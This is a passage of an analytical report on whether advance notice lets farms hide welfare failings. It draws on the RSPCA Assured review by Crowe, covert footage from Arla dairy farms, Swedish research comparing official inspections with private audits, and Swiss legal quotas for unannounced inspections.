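However, that sum treats all standards as equally likely to produce a failing. The comparison depends more on how many of the failings at a planned audit come from the records that the surprise visits skipped. The next table uses invented shares and keeps the total at 1.5 for both kinds of visit.

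| Share of planned-audit failings that come from the skipped records | Planned audit: failings on the remaining standards | Surprise visit: failings on the same standards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| One fifth | 1.2 | 1.5 | 25% more |
| One third | 1.0 | 1.5 | 50% more |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.5 | Twice as many |

The share is probably well above zero, because administrative failings were common even on visits that skipped many of the records. But some of the paperwork failings may have arisen only because the visit was a surprise and records were out of reach that day, which would inflate the total and make farms look worse than they are. Without a breakdown by type, nobody outside the review can tell which effect is larger.

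Crowe may have adjusted for the shorter list, since it wrote that non-compliance numbers had "not differed in proportion to those identified during regular assessments". The RSPCA's published summary does not describe any adjustment or give a figure for planned audits.

In 2023, before the review, most visits were by appointment and 11% of members had five or more breaches, according to a June 2024 report in The Grocer. In Crowe's sample of surprise visits, 7% did. One would expect this lower share if assessors checked fewer standards on surprise visits and farms behaved much the same with or without notice. The figures are also consistent with a modest amount of staging for announced visits.

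### What a count of failings leaves out

Crowe had no severity grades to work with because RSPCA Assured did not yet use them. A total of non-compliances counts a missing signature the same as a pen of pigs without water, so two sets of visits could produce equal totals even if one found mostly paperwork errors and the other mostly neglect.

The filmed farms show that a low count of non-compliances can be misleading. According to the accounts, five of them had five or more non-compliances, but the scheme sanctioned 12. At least seven farms were therefore sanctioned with fewer than five. Some of those sanctions may have been mild or based on the film itself, but a farm with so few non-compliances would still have counted among the reassuring 93% in Crowe's review.

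Getting onto the farms was a smaller problem. Assessors generally waited up to an hour at the gate, which is long enough for a farm to put out straw. Most of the 25 incomplete visits were to sites without certified stock, but in a few cases nobody let the assessor in, or they did so too late. Crowe did not publish how many. If there were five, and all five farms had five or more failings, the share of farms with that many failings would rise from 7% to about 9%, which would not overturn the result. The refusals matter more as a precedent, because a farmer who can turn an assessor away and rebook knows when to expect the visit.

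Crowe did not visit the farms in Animal Rising's film, which RSPCA Assured was investigating separately. Leaving them out hardly affects the average, because a random draw of 225 sites from about 4,000 would have included only two or three of them. But it meant that no outside auditor checked those farms, and RSPCA Assured judged for itself whether its earlier audits there had failed.

The timing of the visits may have mattered more than either. Crowe's visits took place in the months after Animal Rising's report, when the scheme was in the national news and members had good reason to expect an inspection. A farmer who kept the straw topped up that summer would have passed honestly. The results would then reflect farms that were expecting scrutiny, and conditions could be worse in a year with less publicity.

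### Straw bales, wet litter and closed doors

Crowe named the most common failings. Nearly all of them could be corrected within a week, so a farmer with that much notice could have hidden them.

| Common failing | Where assessors found it | Quickest way to make it disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Too few straw bales for the birds to peck at | Laying hens, pullets (young hens), meat chickens, turkeys | Carry in bales: about an hour |
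| Poor access to the outdoor range | Laying hens, pullets | Open the popholes, the low doors in the shed wall: minutes. Cut new ones: days |
| Wet litter | Laying hens | Spread fresh litter: hours, though a leak will soon soak it again |
| Poor water provision | Turkeys, in a small sample | Clean the drinkers: hours. Fit new ones: days or weeks |
| Missing welfare data | Salmon | Find the file, or invent the figures: an evening |

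Animal Justice Project's *Cage Free Exposed*, an earlier campaign investigation, describes popholes that stayed shut on four separate days at an egg farm monitored with hidden cameras and a drone. Closed popholes are the clearest example of a problem that an announced audit can miss, because a farmer who knows the date can open them that morning.

Crowe said that timely intervention could resolve the welfare failings it found. It meant this as reassurance, and it is good news for the animals that no farm has to be rebuilt. But these are also the failings that should be rarer at planned audits if farmers use the notice to fix them.

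The totals were still about equal, and there are two plausible explanations. Farmers may not bother to put out straw even when they expect an assessor, so planned audits find it missing as often as surprise visits do. Or farmers may put out the straw, and planned audits reach a similar total by finding faults in training files and medicine books, which the surprise visits did not check. The first explanation supports Crowe, while the second would mean that advance notice was hiding the failings that affect the animals. RSPCA Assured could settle the matter by publishing how often its planned audits in 2023 recorded missing straw, wet litter and blocked range access, alongside the same figures from the surprise visits.

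### More visits, but how many without notice?

Although Crowe found little wrong with announced audits, it supported the scheme's plan to make more unannounced ones. It suggested that RSPCA Assured collect more data from members in advance, so that assessors could spend their visits looking at animals and following up oddities in the records. It also asked for immediate escalation and sanctions when a farm refuses a visit. These were among 20 recommendations, nine of them high priority, and the RSPCA accepted them all.

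Producers did not object in principle. In Farmers Weekly's *RSPCA to increase unannounced farm inspections*, Lizzie Wilson of the National Pig Association called surprise audits an occasional inconvenience but also a reminder to maintain standards "at all times". She wanted their frequency to depend on risk, as it does at Red Tractor, but that change would sacrifice the main strength of Crowe's random sample.

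Chris Sherwood, then the RSPCA's chief executive, told The Grocer that visits to each farm would rise from one a year to three or four. Toby Baker, who runs RSPCA Assured, later said that the scheme had long planned the increase and that Crowe's review had sped it up. The Grocer noted in 2025 that the plan conflicted with the UK Farm Assurance Review, which had just called for fewer audits.

Visiting every member four times would take about 16,000 assessments. RSPCA Assured's *Annual review 2024* gives 3,965 assessments for 4,015 members, slightly fewer than the year before. The scheme planned to increase its staff by 36%, far too little to cover the difference, so "up to four" can only have meant four visits for some members. Growth will add to the assessors' workload, because each new member needs at least one audit a year. Baker wants more than half of the UK's farmed animals to live under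 RSPCA standards by 2050, according to Public Sector Catering's *RSPCA Assured unveils new look refreshed brand*.

According to the RSPCA's *Trustees' Annual Report and Accounts 2025*, the scheme made 34% more farm visits in 2025 than in 2024, made 30% more unannounced visits, hired more assessors and created the post of scheme investigations manager. If the 34% increase is measured from the 3,965 assessments of 2024, the 2025 total was about 5,300, or 1.3 per member.

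The scheme had promised significantly more unannounced visits and apparently delivered them. However, total visits grew faster, so unannounced visits made up a slightly smaller share of the total in 2025 than in 2024.

The RSPCA has not given the number behind the 30% increase. If the 2024 baseline included only Crowe's 225 visits, the figure for 2025 would be about 290, which is roughly one visit in 18 and enough to reach one member in 14. The figure would be higher if the baseline also included other surprise visits in 2024, and could be much lower if it left Crowe's out. Some of these visits must have gone to members already under sanction, so a farm with a clean record was less likely to get one than the average suggests. No count for 2026 has appeared yet. In 2024 the RSPCA promised to publish a yearly analysis with data on farm visits, which could include the number made without notice.

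The scheme's public statements are vaguer than any of these estimates. It tells shoppers that members "may also receive unannounced spot checks" and tells members that they "may receive unannounced additional visits". An earlier page for members, *When Will Your Assessment Take Place?*, already used almost the same wording. "May" would be accurate whether the scheme made five surprise visits a year or 500, so shoppers cannot tell from it that anything changed after 2024.

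RSPCA Assured made some progress on severity in October 2025, when it published a sanctions policy that defines a major non-compliance as one likely to cause fear, distress, discomfort, pain, injury or disease. A first major non-compliance may lead to a formal warning, probably followed by an unannounced inspection. The policy does not list a refused visit among its examples of serious breaches, but it does allow sanctions for breaking the membership agreement.

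The RSPCA has been slower to introduce cameras. In its response to Crowe, it said it would explore body-worn cameras for assessors and more CCTV on members' sites, and its *Trustees' Report and Accounts 2024* still describes the scheme as exploring whether they are feasible. A body camera records what the assessor saw, so a colleague can check whether the report left anything out, but it shows only the day of the visit. Fixed cameras could cover the rest of the year, so a farmer could not prepare for them by tidying up once.

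RSPCA Assured has required fixed cameras in slaughterhouses since 2011. In December 2024, Animal Rising published footage of alleged abuse at three slaughterhouses in the scheme and a salmon harvesting site. The RSPCA called the film very distressing, but established that some of the animals shown, including all the cows and sheep, were not part of the scheme. RSPCA Assured suspended all three slaughterhouses. It then expelled one for significant welfare failings and readmitted the other two on condition of six extra unannounced visits within a year and monthly reports of any welfare incidents on their CCTV. Cameras were already running, and the last condition suggests that the scheme also needed someone to review the recordings and report what was on them.

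### Footage since the review

Campaigners have continued to film farms that the scheme certifies. A February 2026 case shows how little a single surprise visit can settle. After receiving film of a pig farm, RSPCA Assured sent an investigations manager there without notice within 24 hours. The manager found clean, active pigs with plenty of straw, according to RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* (2026). To explain some of the film, the scheme said that injured pigs had already been under treatment in a hospital pen and that some of the dark marks on the animals were identification ink.

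RSPCA Assured still issued a formal warning, because it had to be confident that the farm followed the standards "at all times". It also advised the farm to keep its bedding topped up, and planned another unannounced visit within six months. The producer group cancelled the site's membership before that visit. The warning would be hard to explain after a wholly clean result unless the scheme accepted that good conditions on the day of the visit did not rule out bad ones on the day of filming. Straw takes an hour to spread, so the same farm could have had both in the same week.

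Viva!, a vegan campaigning charity, has concentrated on free-range eggs, where RSPCA Assured covers about 70% of the UK's laying hens. Viva!'s *Investigation* into Kilforge and Lower Bellamore, two certified farms in Herefordshire, describes crowded sheds, dead birds among the living, and many hens with moderate to severe feather loss. Farm workers can remove dead birds before an audit, but they cannot reverse feather loss. If it was as widespread as Viva! reports, an assessor would have seen it even on an announced visit, and the fault would lie with the standards or the assessor's judgement. In November 2026 the charity also published covert footage from Merri-Folde Farm (Viva!'s *Investigation* (2026)), which it presented as proof that free-range egg production as a whole rests on a fallacy.

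Animal Rising counts at least 33 investigations of RSPCA Assured farms by animal protection groups over 16 years, and argues that so many cases cannot all be "one bad apple". That is a reasonable reply to anyone who claims that bad farms are rare exceptions, though Sherwood made a more modest claim, telling The Grocer that "no scheme can be 100% fool-proof". The count does not give a failure rate for the scheme's some 4,000 members, because it covers only about two investigations a year, at farms that campaigners chose.

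### The campaign to abolish the scheme

The RSPCA lost some of its best-known supporters over the film. Its president, the broadcaster Chris Packham, called the June 2024 footage "utterly indefensible" and asked the charity to suspend the scheme. The musician Brian May resigned as vice-president that September. Packham left in December, after the slaughterhouse film, saying he had been "unable to see the reforms I needed to see". Pig World reported that a coalition of 60 organisations and public figures, including Ricky Gervais and Joanna Lumley, wanted the scheme scrapped.

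Packham's complaint was partly about enforcement, and better audits might have addressed it. Matthew Glover, the founder of the Veganuary campaign, objects to the endorsement itself, and paid for advertisements on the London Underground that told passengers not to trust the label. He told The Grocer that endorsing farming and slaughter under the RSPCA's name would be wrong "even if the scheme operated flawlessly". In his view, a charity that exists to prevent cruelty cannot endorse industries that depend on animal suffering. Because he objects to what the standards permit, Crowe's findings do not bear on his argument, and even weekly unannounced visits to every farm would not address it.

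Other campaigners ask for something in between. In *Tell the RSPCA to End Support for Factory Farming!*, PETA UK, part of the For All Animals coalition, calls on the RSPCA to stop certifying factory farms. The RSPCA could in principle do this by excluding the most intensive systems and keeping the scheme for the rest. That would greatly reduce the scheme's coverage, since Animal Rising's list included a farm licensed to keep up to 64,000 hens indoors, and the scheme has its greatest reach in eggs.

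The RSPCA answers that the animals would be worse off without the scheme. The state inspects only about 3% of farms for welfare, and no specific law protects salmon, turkeys, dairy cattle or sheep. RSPCA Assured requires slower-growing breeds of chicken and forbids cages and farrowing crates, the narrow stalls in which many sows give birth. Sherwood argued that there would be "a race to the bottom" if the charity withdrew. The RSPCA also campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products and says it wants a world in which nobody needs the scheme.

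This is a serious argument, but Crowe's review supports it less than the RSPCA has suggested. Sherwood took the review as confirmation that the scheme was "adding benefit for farmed animals". Crowe compared member farms with the RSPCA's standards. To show a benefit, the review would have had to compare them with similar farms outside the scheme, or with what members would do if they left. Supermarkets might then keep some of the rules in their own contracts and drop others. The case for a benefit depends on the standards, which go beyond the law in several respects, and on members keeping to them between visits.

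The scheme also has a financial interest in the outcome, because licence and membership fees are its only regular source of income and each expulsion reduces them. Its accounts list the activists' campaign as the principal risk of 2024 but report that it had no effect on income. Licence fees rose from £4.3 million to £4.9 million. Public trust in the label held at 66%, according to YouGov figures quoted by The Grocer. Shoppers and retailers had evidently not penalised the scheme for the footage, so most of the pressure for surprise visits came from campaigners who would rather see it close.

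## Arla's dairy farms: private audits, official inspections and covert footage

About 8,000 farmers in seven European countries, roughly 2,000 of them British, own the dairy co-operative Arla (Arla, 2025). Campaigners have covertly filmed some of the British farms, much as Animal Rising filmed RSPCA Assured farms. In Sweden, researchers have compared Arla's own announced audits with mostly unannounced county inspections. Together, the British and Swedish evidence can be used to compare what Arla's auditors and state inspectors find with what hidden cameras record.

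### The footage of November 2026

In early November 2026, the campaign group Animal Justice Project released footage from 16 Arla farms in 13 English counties. Between October 2025 and September 2026, its investigators filmed undercover at ten of the farms and visited the other six on Open Farm Sunday, when farms invite the public in. Jenny Mace, an animal welfare expert commissioned by the group, counted 360 incidents that she considered possible breaches of welfare law or of Arla's or Red Tractor's standards. According to FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026), the incidents included 50 cases of serious lameness, and the film appeared to show people kicking cows, hitting them with objects and dragging them across concrete. No court or regulator has ruled on Mace's count.

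Animal Justice Project's *The Big Milk Con* reports that a dead calf lay in a wheelbarrow in a shed on a Dorset farm for at least three days. It also reports that someone on a Derbyshire farm used a hip hoist attached to a vehicle to drag a cow that could not stand, although the British Cattle Veterinary Association says such hoists are only for lifting. The campaign also objects to a worker taking a calf from its mother 25 minutes after birth. Dairy farms typically separate cows and calves within a day, so that complaint is mainly about dairy farming itself, and unannounced audits would not address it.

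*Arla launches probe into dairy welfare allegations* (Case, 2026) reported on 3 November that Arla had opened an urgent investigation. The same day, the company confirmed that it had found unacceptable behaviour and had stopped collecting milk from "a number of the farms involved". It put the affected farms on corrective plans with extra training and monitoring. Arla's admission is stronger evidence than the campaign's count, because the company had a strong incentive to deny the allegations if it could.

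As of 4 November, Arla had not disclosed how many farms it had suspended or for how long. Tesco also suspended farms while it investigated. Its statement did not name them, but *Udder disgrace at Morrisons* (Montague, 2026) lists three Tesco suppliers among the filmed farms: Kingston Hill Farm in Oxfordshire, Oak Lodge Farm in Leicestershire and Bramley Farm in Northamptonshire. The article links two other farms to Morrisons, which called the footage deeply concerning but announced no suspensions.

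One of those two, Church Farm in Bedfordshire, said it was "devastated" to be included and raised serious safety concerns after the campaign named it (Roffe, 2026, *Carlton dairy farm "devastated" by inclusion in undercover animal welfare exposé*). The other farmers do not appear to have replied publicly.

Arla requires its British members to meet both its own standard, Arlagården, and Red Tractor's. The filmed farms therefore came under both schemes. Tesco's suppliers must also meet the supermarket's own welfare requirements. Red Tractor questioned the use of edited footage and asked when and where it was filmed so that it could investigate properly.

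Campaigners said that Arla should not investigate its own members, especially because some of the farms belonged to senior representatives of the co-operative, including at least one board director. An outside company, SGS, carries out Arla's audits, but Arla decides what happens to a farm that does badly. This is a conflict of interest, although Arla did act against some of its owners in this case.

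### What the farms' audits could have seen

Neither the companies nor the campaigners appear to have published when any of the 16 farms was last audited, or how much notice the farmer received. The schemes' rules give only a rough idea. Arla (2021) allowed up to three years between basic audits and required two weeks' notice of each. Red Tractor audits dairy farms every 18 months, usually with up to 28 days' notice. If those intervals still apply and auditors spread their visits evenly, about three of the ten covertly filmed farms had a basic Arla audit during the 12-month investigation, and six or seven had a Red Tractor audit. It is not known whether any of these audits took place while the cameras were running, as at Rosebury Farm.

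Under the 2021 rules, a basic audit took between 1.5 and 2.5 hours. The checklist had 117 points, of which 59 concerned milk quality and food safety and 30 concerned animal welfare. Between audits, farmers scored their own cows every three months for lameness, cleanliness, injuries and body condition.

Arla also chose some farms for extra audits based on bacteria and cell counts in their milk, antibiotic residues, cow deaths and earlier critical failings. This identifies badly run farms better than Red Tractor's reliance on announced audits, because a farmer cannot lower a year's death count the day before a visit. However, rough handling may not affect the milk, and farms still got two weeks' notice of the extra audits.

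Arla also selected farms at random for spot checks, but gave them 48 hours' notice. Only audits prompted by a complaint or a media report could take place at "very short notice". In the foreword to the same rules, Arla's chairman wrote that he wanted every farm to be presentable to "unannounced guests" at any time.

After the 2026 footage, Arla promised more unannounced audits, yearly training in animal handling for all farm staff, and tighter limits on some handling practices and equipment. If those audits come with 48 hours' notice, as the spot checks did, farmers will still have time to tidy up. Training might reduce rough handling more than any audit, provided staff are rough because they don't know how to handle animals properly rather than because they lose their temper.

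The rules on suspension also gave farmers some control over the timing of audits. Arla stopped collecting a suspended farm's milk for at least four days and resumed only when the farm passed another audit. The farmer told Arla when the farm was ready for that audit, giving at least two working days' notice. Losing several days' milk sales is a serious penalty, but the farmer could prepare for the audit that ended it.

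Arla reported that, for each of its four welfare measures, more than 99% of the farms it audited in 2024 had no major issue. Montague reports that the figure for mobility in Arla's 2025 annual report was 99.8%, but that a farm had a "major" issue only if more than 15% of its cows were lame. A farm with 200 cows could therefore have 30 lame cows and still count as having no major mobility issue.

The footage does not necessarily contradict these results. Fifty cases of serious lameness across ten farms is an average of five per farm, or 2.5% of a herd of 200. Hidden cameras would not have recorded every lame cow, so the true figure may have been higher, but all ten farms could still have been below Arla's threshold. If so, lameness was missing from the published results more because of the threshold than because farms had advance notice of audits.

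### The value of covert footage

Covert footage has an advantage over any audit because the people filmed do not know that an outsider is watching. Even an assessor who arrives without warning changes how people behave from that moment on. A hidden camera can also record for weeks.

An undercover worker can also see how staff treat animals in front of colleagues. In 2025, one filmed for several weeks at Lowfields Farm, an Arla supplier in North Yorkshire. Agriland describes footage of farm hands allegedly beating cows with pipes, ropes and pliers, and of a worker kicking a cow that was lying down after calving. Arla suspended the farmer and said the people filmed no longer worked there. The farm had been Red Tractor certified, according to the BBC's *Farmer suspended after claims of dairy cow abuse*.

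Long periods of filming can record handling incidents that a short visit would probably miss. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a camera runs for three weeks, or about 500 hours, and records 36 incidents, Mace's average for the ten covertly filmed farms. That is one incident every 14 hours. If the incidents fell at random, a two-hour visit would have a 13% chance of coinciding with at least one, even if nobody behaved differently in front of the assessor. The length of observation matters less for lameness, because an assessor can see that a cow is lame at any hour.

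Farmers who take part in Open Farm Sunday know the date well ahead and can prepare for it, so the visits to the six open farms were close to announced visits. Montague attributes all the alleged breaches to the ten covertly filmed farms, which suggests that the open days added few or none. Farms may look much better when they expect visitors, but a few hours on a public route would reveal less than hidden cameras even without preparation, and the six farms may have been better run.

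Arla's own checks have a similar limitation. The company said it had assessed other farms in the investigation, where no specific concerns had come up, and found no problems with animal handling. But an assessor who visited after the story broke was unlikely to see anyone mistreat a cow.

As with Animal Rising's film, the choice of farms limits what the footage can show about the others. Animal Justice Project says it set out to prove that Lowfields was no exception, which gave it a reason to look for bad farms. Ten bad farms chosen that way could, in principle, be the only ones among 2,000. If ten Arla farms had instead been picked at random and all had serious failings, it would be reasonable to conclude that most of Arla's British farms had them, and probably at least three-quarters.

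The choice of clips creates the same problem within each farm. Thirty-six incidents in 50 hours of film would suggest routine brutality, while the same number in 5,000 hours would suggest occasional lapses, and viewers of the edited version cannot tell how many hours were recorded. Campaigners could reduce this doubt by publishing that figure and giving the full film to someone independent. Choosing farms at random from a list could reduce the doubt about which farms were filmed, though it would not make filming without permission more acceptable to farmers.

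Some footage is also hard to interpret without further explanation. In Kent, Viva! filmed lame cows with their hind legs shackled together. According to Food Manufacture's *Costa milk supplier animal cruelty claims ‘unfounded’* (2023), the shackles appeared to be there to stop the cows doing the splits, although they look cruel. Viva! also reported emaciated animals. Red Tractor called the claims of mistreatment unfounded.

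Visits made after footage emerges often fail to settle the dispute. In August 2023, Viva! reported rough handling at Tafarn y Bugail, a dairy farm in Wales, to the authorities. Red Tractor then carried out a spot audit, and First Milk, which buys the farm's milk, conducted a review. FoodBev reported that they found "nothing to suggest a systemic issue at the farm". These findings are evidence against claims about the farm's buildings or the general condition of its herd, but much weaker evidence about whether workers had kicked cows in the udder some weeks earlier.

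Delays in releasing footage make this worse. When Red Tractor (2025) suspended Somerby Top Farm, a pig farm, in August 2025, it noted that the filming had begun in May 2024. Campaigners may wait because a longer record shows a pattern and a larger release gets more attention.

### County inspectors and Arla's auditors in Sweden

Inspection records cover far more farms than campaigners can film, and they include farms where nothing was wrong. *Non-Compliance and Follow-Up in Swedish Official and Private Animal Welfare Control* (Lundmark Hedman, Hultgren and colleagues, 2018) used such records to compare Arla's audits with official inspections in Västra Götaland, a county in south-western Sweden, from 2010 to 2013. County inspectors checked farms against animal welfare law, and Arla's auditors against Arlagården. Arla routinely gave advance notice, while the county did so in only 11% of its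 cases.

The researchers counted each first visit and any follow-ups as one case. The county found at least one non-compliance in 58% of its 599 cases, which covered 458 farms. Arla found at least one in 51% of its 665 cases, which covered 472 farms. Both had visited 328 of the farms, though on different days, and at nearly half of these the two visits were within six months of each other.

A gap of seven percentage points is smaller than one might expect if staging were widespread. But the two bodies differed in what they found, and those differences are better evidence of the effect of notice than the totals are. The next table shows how often each body recorded each of seven common failings, per 100 cases. The last column gives the median time Arla's auditors allowed for correction, a rough guide to how quickly the company thought a farmer could act.

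| Failing | County, per 100 cases | Arla, per 100 cases | Time Arla allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty animals | 25 | 15 | 7 days |
| Wet or dirty lying areas | 26 | 11 | 8.5 days |
| Poor feed or water supply | 14 | 14 | 7 days |
| Risk of injury | 10 | 4 | 30 days |
| Missing facilities, such as pens for sick or calving cows | 11 | 5 | 90 days |
| Thin animals | 4 | 4 | 30 days |
| Long claws | 4 | 6 | 30 days |

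If advance notice lets farmers hide failings, Arla's audits should find fewer of the problems that farmers can fix quickly and about as many of those that take longer to fix. The figures for dirty lying areas and thin cows fit this well. A farmer can put down fresh bedding the morning before an audit but cannot fatten a thin cow in two weeks. The researchers suggest that notice may explain some of the differences in this way.

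Other rows do not fit this pattern. A calving pen takes months to build, yet Arla recorded missing pens and similar failings half as often as the county did, probably because Arlagården had fewer rules about buildings. Feed and water problems are often quick to fix, but Arla found them as often as the county did. The researchers attribute part of this to a rule Arla introduced in January 2012 requiring that calves always have access to water, after which more farms fell short.

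Even the difference in dirty animals may be partly due to different methods of assessment. The law protects each animal, so one filthy cow could count as a breach, while Arla judged the herd as a group. Auditors' instructions can also have a large effect on results. Over ten years, Arla's count of failings in cleanliness, body condition and claw health more than doubled because guidelines, training and focus changed, although the requirements stayed the same.

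The county's choice of farms may also have raised its total, but it does not look like the main explanation. The county visited some farms after complaints and others because it considered them high-risk, whereas Arla visited all its members about every three years. Once the researchers had allowed for factors such as season and housing, complaint-based and risk-based inspections were no more likely than random ones to find a failing.

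For both the county and Arla, the odds of finding a failing in summer were less than a third of those in winter, when cows live indoors and grow thick coats that are hard to keep clean. Season could explain the gap between the two bodies' results only if they tended to visit at different times of year. The county also made summer visits to check that cows were out on pasture, and on these visits its inspectors usually did not look inside the buildings. This would have lowered the county's rate of failings, so the gap might have been wider if both bodies had always done full inspections.

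Surprisingly, the county's odds of finding a failing were about twice as high when it gave notice as when it did not. The researchers suspect that this reflects which farmers received notice. Inspectors mostly called ahead when they expected practical difficulties, for example because the farmer had been absent before, and such farms may already have had more problems. The effect was only just statistically significant, and notice made no clear difference to the number of failings.

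The Swedish data are therefore consistent with farmers cleaning up for Arla's audits, but they cannot show how much of the difference came from advance notice. Measuring that would require the same inspectors to use the same checklist on comparable farms, with the farmers who got advance notice chosen at random.

Arla followed up more consistently than the county, which did not follow up 27% of its cases with failings, against 2% for Arla. Arla recorded full compliance in 89% of such cases and the county in 42%. But in 64% of its cases with failings, Arla accepted a signed statement from the farmer that the problem was fixed. When the county did not go back in person, it asked for evidence such as a photo or a vet's certificate. A signed statement does not show whether the farmer changed the daily routine or only cleaned up for the auditor's visit.

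Arla temporarily refused milk from eight farms, about 2% of those it visited, and the county issued formal orders in 9% of the cases where it found failings. Because penalties were so rare, surprise visits by the county would have had only a modest deterrent effect.

### What Swedish inspectors think

*Official and private animal welfare inspectors' perception of their own on-site inspections* (Lundmark Hedman, Ewerlöf and colleagues, 2025) reports what inspectors and auditors thought of surprise visits. The researchers sent a questionnaire to all 254 official animal welfare inspectors in Sweden and, through four audit organisations, to 30 private auditors. In April and May 2021, 108 inspectors (43%) and 22 auditors (73%) responded.

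Among the official inspectors, 47% agreed that unannounced inspections promote animal welfare more effectively than announced ones, as did 48% of the private auditors. The scale had a neutral option, so the rest did not necessarily disagree. The figures are almost identical even though the inspectors often arrive unannounced and the auditors mostly make appointments. However, only 21 auditors answered the question, so the true share among private auditors could easily be 30% or 70%.

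Both groups also saw a drawback to unannounced visits, with 76% of each agreeing that giving notice makes for a more pleasant atmosphere and a better conversation with the animal keeper. This matters in practice because a farmer who feels ambushed may be less willing to explain why the calves are thin or to listen to what the law requires.

During planned inspections, 19 of 21 private auditors (91%) found animal keepers calm and relaxed, compared with 51 of 100 official inspectors. Advance notice may explain part of this difference, since private auditors usually make appointments. But official inspectors represent an authority that can seize animals, and they select many farms because of past problems. They also see many pet owners, with nearly three-quarters saying that premises with dogs were among those they mainly inspected. Most official inspectors had been threatened at some point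 in their work, compared with fewer than a third of private auditors.

The survey provides little information about Arla itself, because only two of the 22 private auditors inspected farms under Arlagården. Most of the auditors inspected farms under KRAV, a Swedish organic standard that requires an audit about once a year.

Several official inspectors complained that they often found obvious or serious problems on farms that a private company had recently audited. If that is accurate, the auditors may have missed problems that farmers hid, or noticed problems and let them pass. The survey gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Nine of the 22 private auditors said they sometimes accepted minor failings if the animals were generally well kept, compared with a fifth of official inspectors, although the groups were too small for this difference to be conclusive. The inspectors may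 also remember the worst cases best, and conditions on a farm can decline in the weeks between visits.

Comparing reports on the same farm would help to separate these explanations, but the two groups rarely exchange information. Only 3% of official inspectors said their county had a routine for telling the private audit company when they found substantial welfare problems. Without one, a certifier may never learn what a surprise inspection found on a farm that had passed the certifier's audit.

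## Rules that require a fixed share of farm visits without notice

Red Tractor and Arla decide for themselves how many of their visits to make without notice, but Swiss federal law sets a minimum share for public farm inspections. The 26 cantons, the country's regional governments, carry out these inspections or contract outside bodies to do so. Inspectors enforce the law, and their findings can cost a farmer subsidies, whereas a farm assurance scheme can only take away its label. Even when the share of unannounced visits seems high, a farm can go a decade or more without one.

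### Animal protection law and welfare subsidies

Swiss farms face two kinds of welfare inspection, each with its own quota for unannounced visits. Cantonal veterinary services check whether farms obey animal protection law, which applies to everyone who keeps livestock. Subsidy inspectors check farms that claim state payments for especially animal-friendly housing or regular access to the outdoors. A farm can break the subsidy rules without breaking the law. More than 35,000 farms received these subsidies in 2020.

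The animal protection quotas come from a Swiss government ordinance, the *Verordnung über den mehrjährigen nationalen Kontrollplan für die Lebensmittelkette und die Gebrauchsgegenstände* (Bundesrat, 2020). The subsidy quotas appear in the *Weisungen und Erläuterungen zur Verordnung über die Koordination der Kontrollen auf Landwirtschaftsbetrieben* (BLW, 2025), the federal agriculture office's guide to a separate ordinance.

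| | Animal protection law | Welfare subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between basic checks | 4 years | 8 years |
| Minimum share without notice | 20% of basic checks, 40% of all checks | 40% of basic checks and 40% of risk-based checks |
| In force since | January 2021 | January 2020 |

Basic checks take place on a regular schedule. The figure for all checks also includes follow-ups, visits after a tip-off and visits to farms that the canton considers risky.

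The agriculture office counts a subsidy check as unannounced only if the farmer had no warning, not even a phone call shortly beforehand. GLOBALG.A.P.'s "unannounced" audits, which allow up to 48 hours' warning, would not qualify.

### From 10% to 40%

In 2019 the minimum for both kinds of inspection was still 10%. Seven cantons fell short in one year under that rule, according to 1815.ch's *Zu wenig unangemeldete Kontrollen*. Valais made 5.8% of its animal protection visits without notice, four cantons in central Switzerland averaged 3%, and Geneva gave every farmer notice. The cantons blamed staff shortages and said that inspectors who came without an appointment often found the doors locked. The federal veterinary office had no means of punishing cantons that missed the minimum.

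The new, higher minimum of 40% resulted from a scandal over neglected horses at a breeder's farm in Hefenhofen, in the canton of Thurgau, according to Stöhr's *Zwischen Tierschutz und Schikane*, an April 2020 article in the magazine Tierwelt. Martin Rufer, director of the Swiss farmers' union, told the journalist Gamp (2021) that the media response to cases such as Hefenhofen had led authorities to take enforcement very seriously.

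Stöhr expected the 40% to apply to basic checks of animal protection. The ordinance the government adopted the following month set only 20% for these, and 40% for all checks together. This is much weaker, because cantons already make most follow-up and tip-off visits without notice. In 2023, 10,746 farms had a basic check and another 3,225 had only other kinds of check, about 84% of which were unannounced. If each farm is counted as having one check, the cantons could have reached 40% overall while still announcing nearly three-quarters of their basic checks.

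The cantons far exceeded the quota: 53% of basic checks and 60% of all checks were unannounced, according to the federal veterinary office's annual report for 2023, *Mehrjähriger Nationaler Kontrollplan für die Lebensmittelkette und die Gebrauchsgegenstände*. The share of basic checks had already reached about 35% in 2018, when the law required only 10%. The quota therefore cannot explain all of the increase, and its main use may be to raise the share in cantons that lag behind. National totals are a poor test of this, because the average could be high even if one canton still warned every farmer, as Geneva once did.

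Eight cantons missed the new 40% minimum for unannounced subsidy checks in 2020, its first year, Gamp reported. The agriculture office told each of them to comply the following year. Some had misread the rule. Others said that the pause in inspections during the Covid pandemic had prevented them from making all their planned surprise visits. A pause reduces the number of surprise visits but not necessarily their share, so it explains the shortfall only if the cancelled visits were mostly unannounced. The government specified in an amendment to the Bundesrat's *Verordnung über die Koordination der Kontrollen auf Landwirtschaftsbetrieben* (2022) that the minimum applies in each canton.

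### How often a surprise visit falls

How often a farm gets an unannounced visit depends on both the required share and the total number of visits. If a farm has one basic check every four years, a 40% share means an unannounced check about once every ten years, compared with about once every 40 years under the old 10% share. The next table also shows the chance that a farm goes 20 years, or five basic checks, without an unannounced one, assuming every check is equally likely to be unannounced.

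| Share of basic checks without notice | Average gap between surprises | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (old minimum) | 40 years | 59% |
| 20% (present minimum) | 20 years | 33% |
| 40% | 10 years | 8% |
| 53% (actual share in 2023) | 7.5 years | 2% |

Subsidy checks have a higher minimum share of unannounced visits, at 40%, but a longer interval of eight years, so the legal minimum again averages one unannounced visit per farm every 20 years. Many cantons visit more often than required. In 2017, inspectors checked 44% of the farms in the welfare programmes and made 5,993 of those visits without notice, enough to reach one farm in six that year.

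Farmers can also narrow down when a visit might come. Cantons try to give each farm no more than one basic check per calendar year, so a farmer who has had one in February can be fairly confident that the next will not come before January. Some checks also depend on the season. Basel-Landschaft planned its 2020 welfare subsidy checks for March and April because inspectors cannot assess compliance with some housing rules once cattle are out at pasture. A farmer there could therefore guess the months of an inspection, even without knowing the day. When the pandemic ruled out those months, the canton postponed the checks to the next year and visited only 3% of its 638 eligible farms in 2020.

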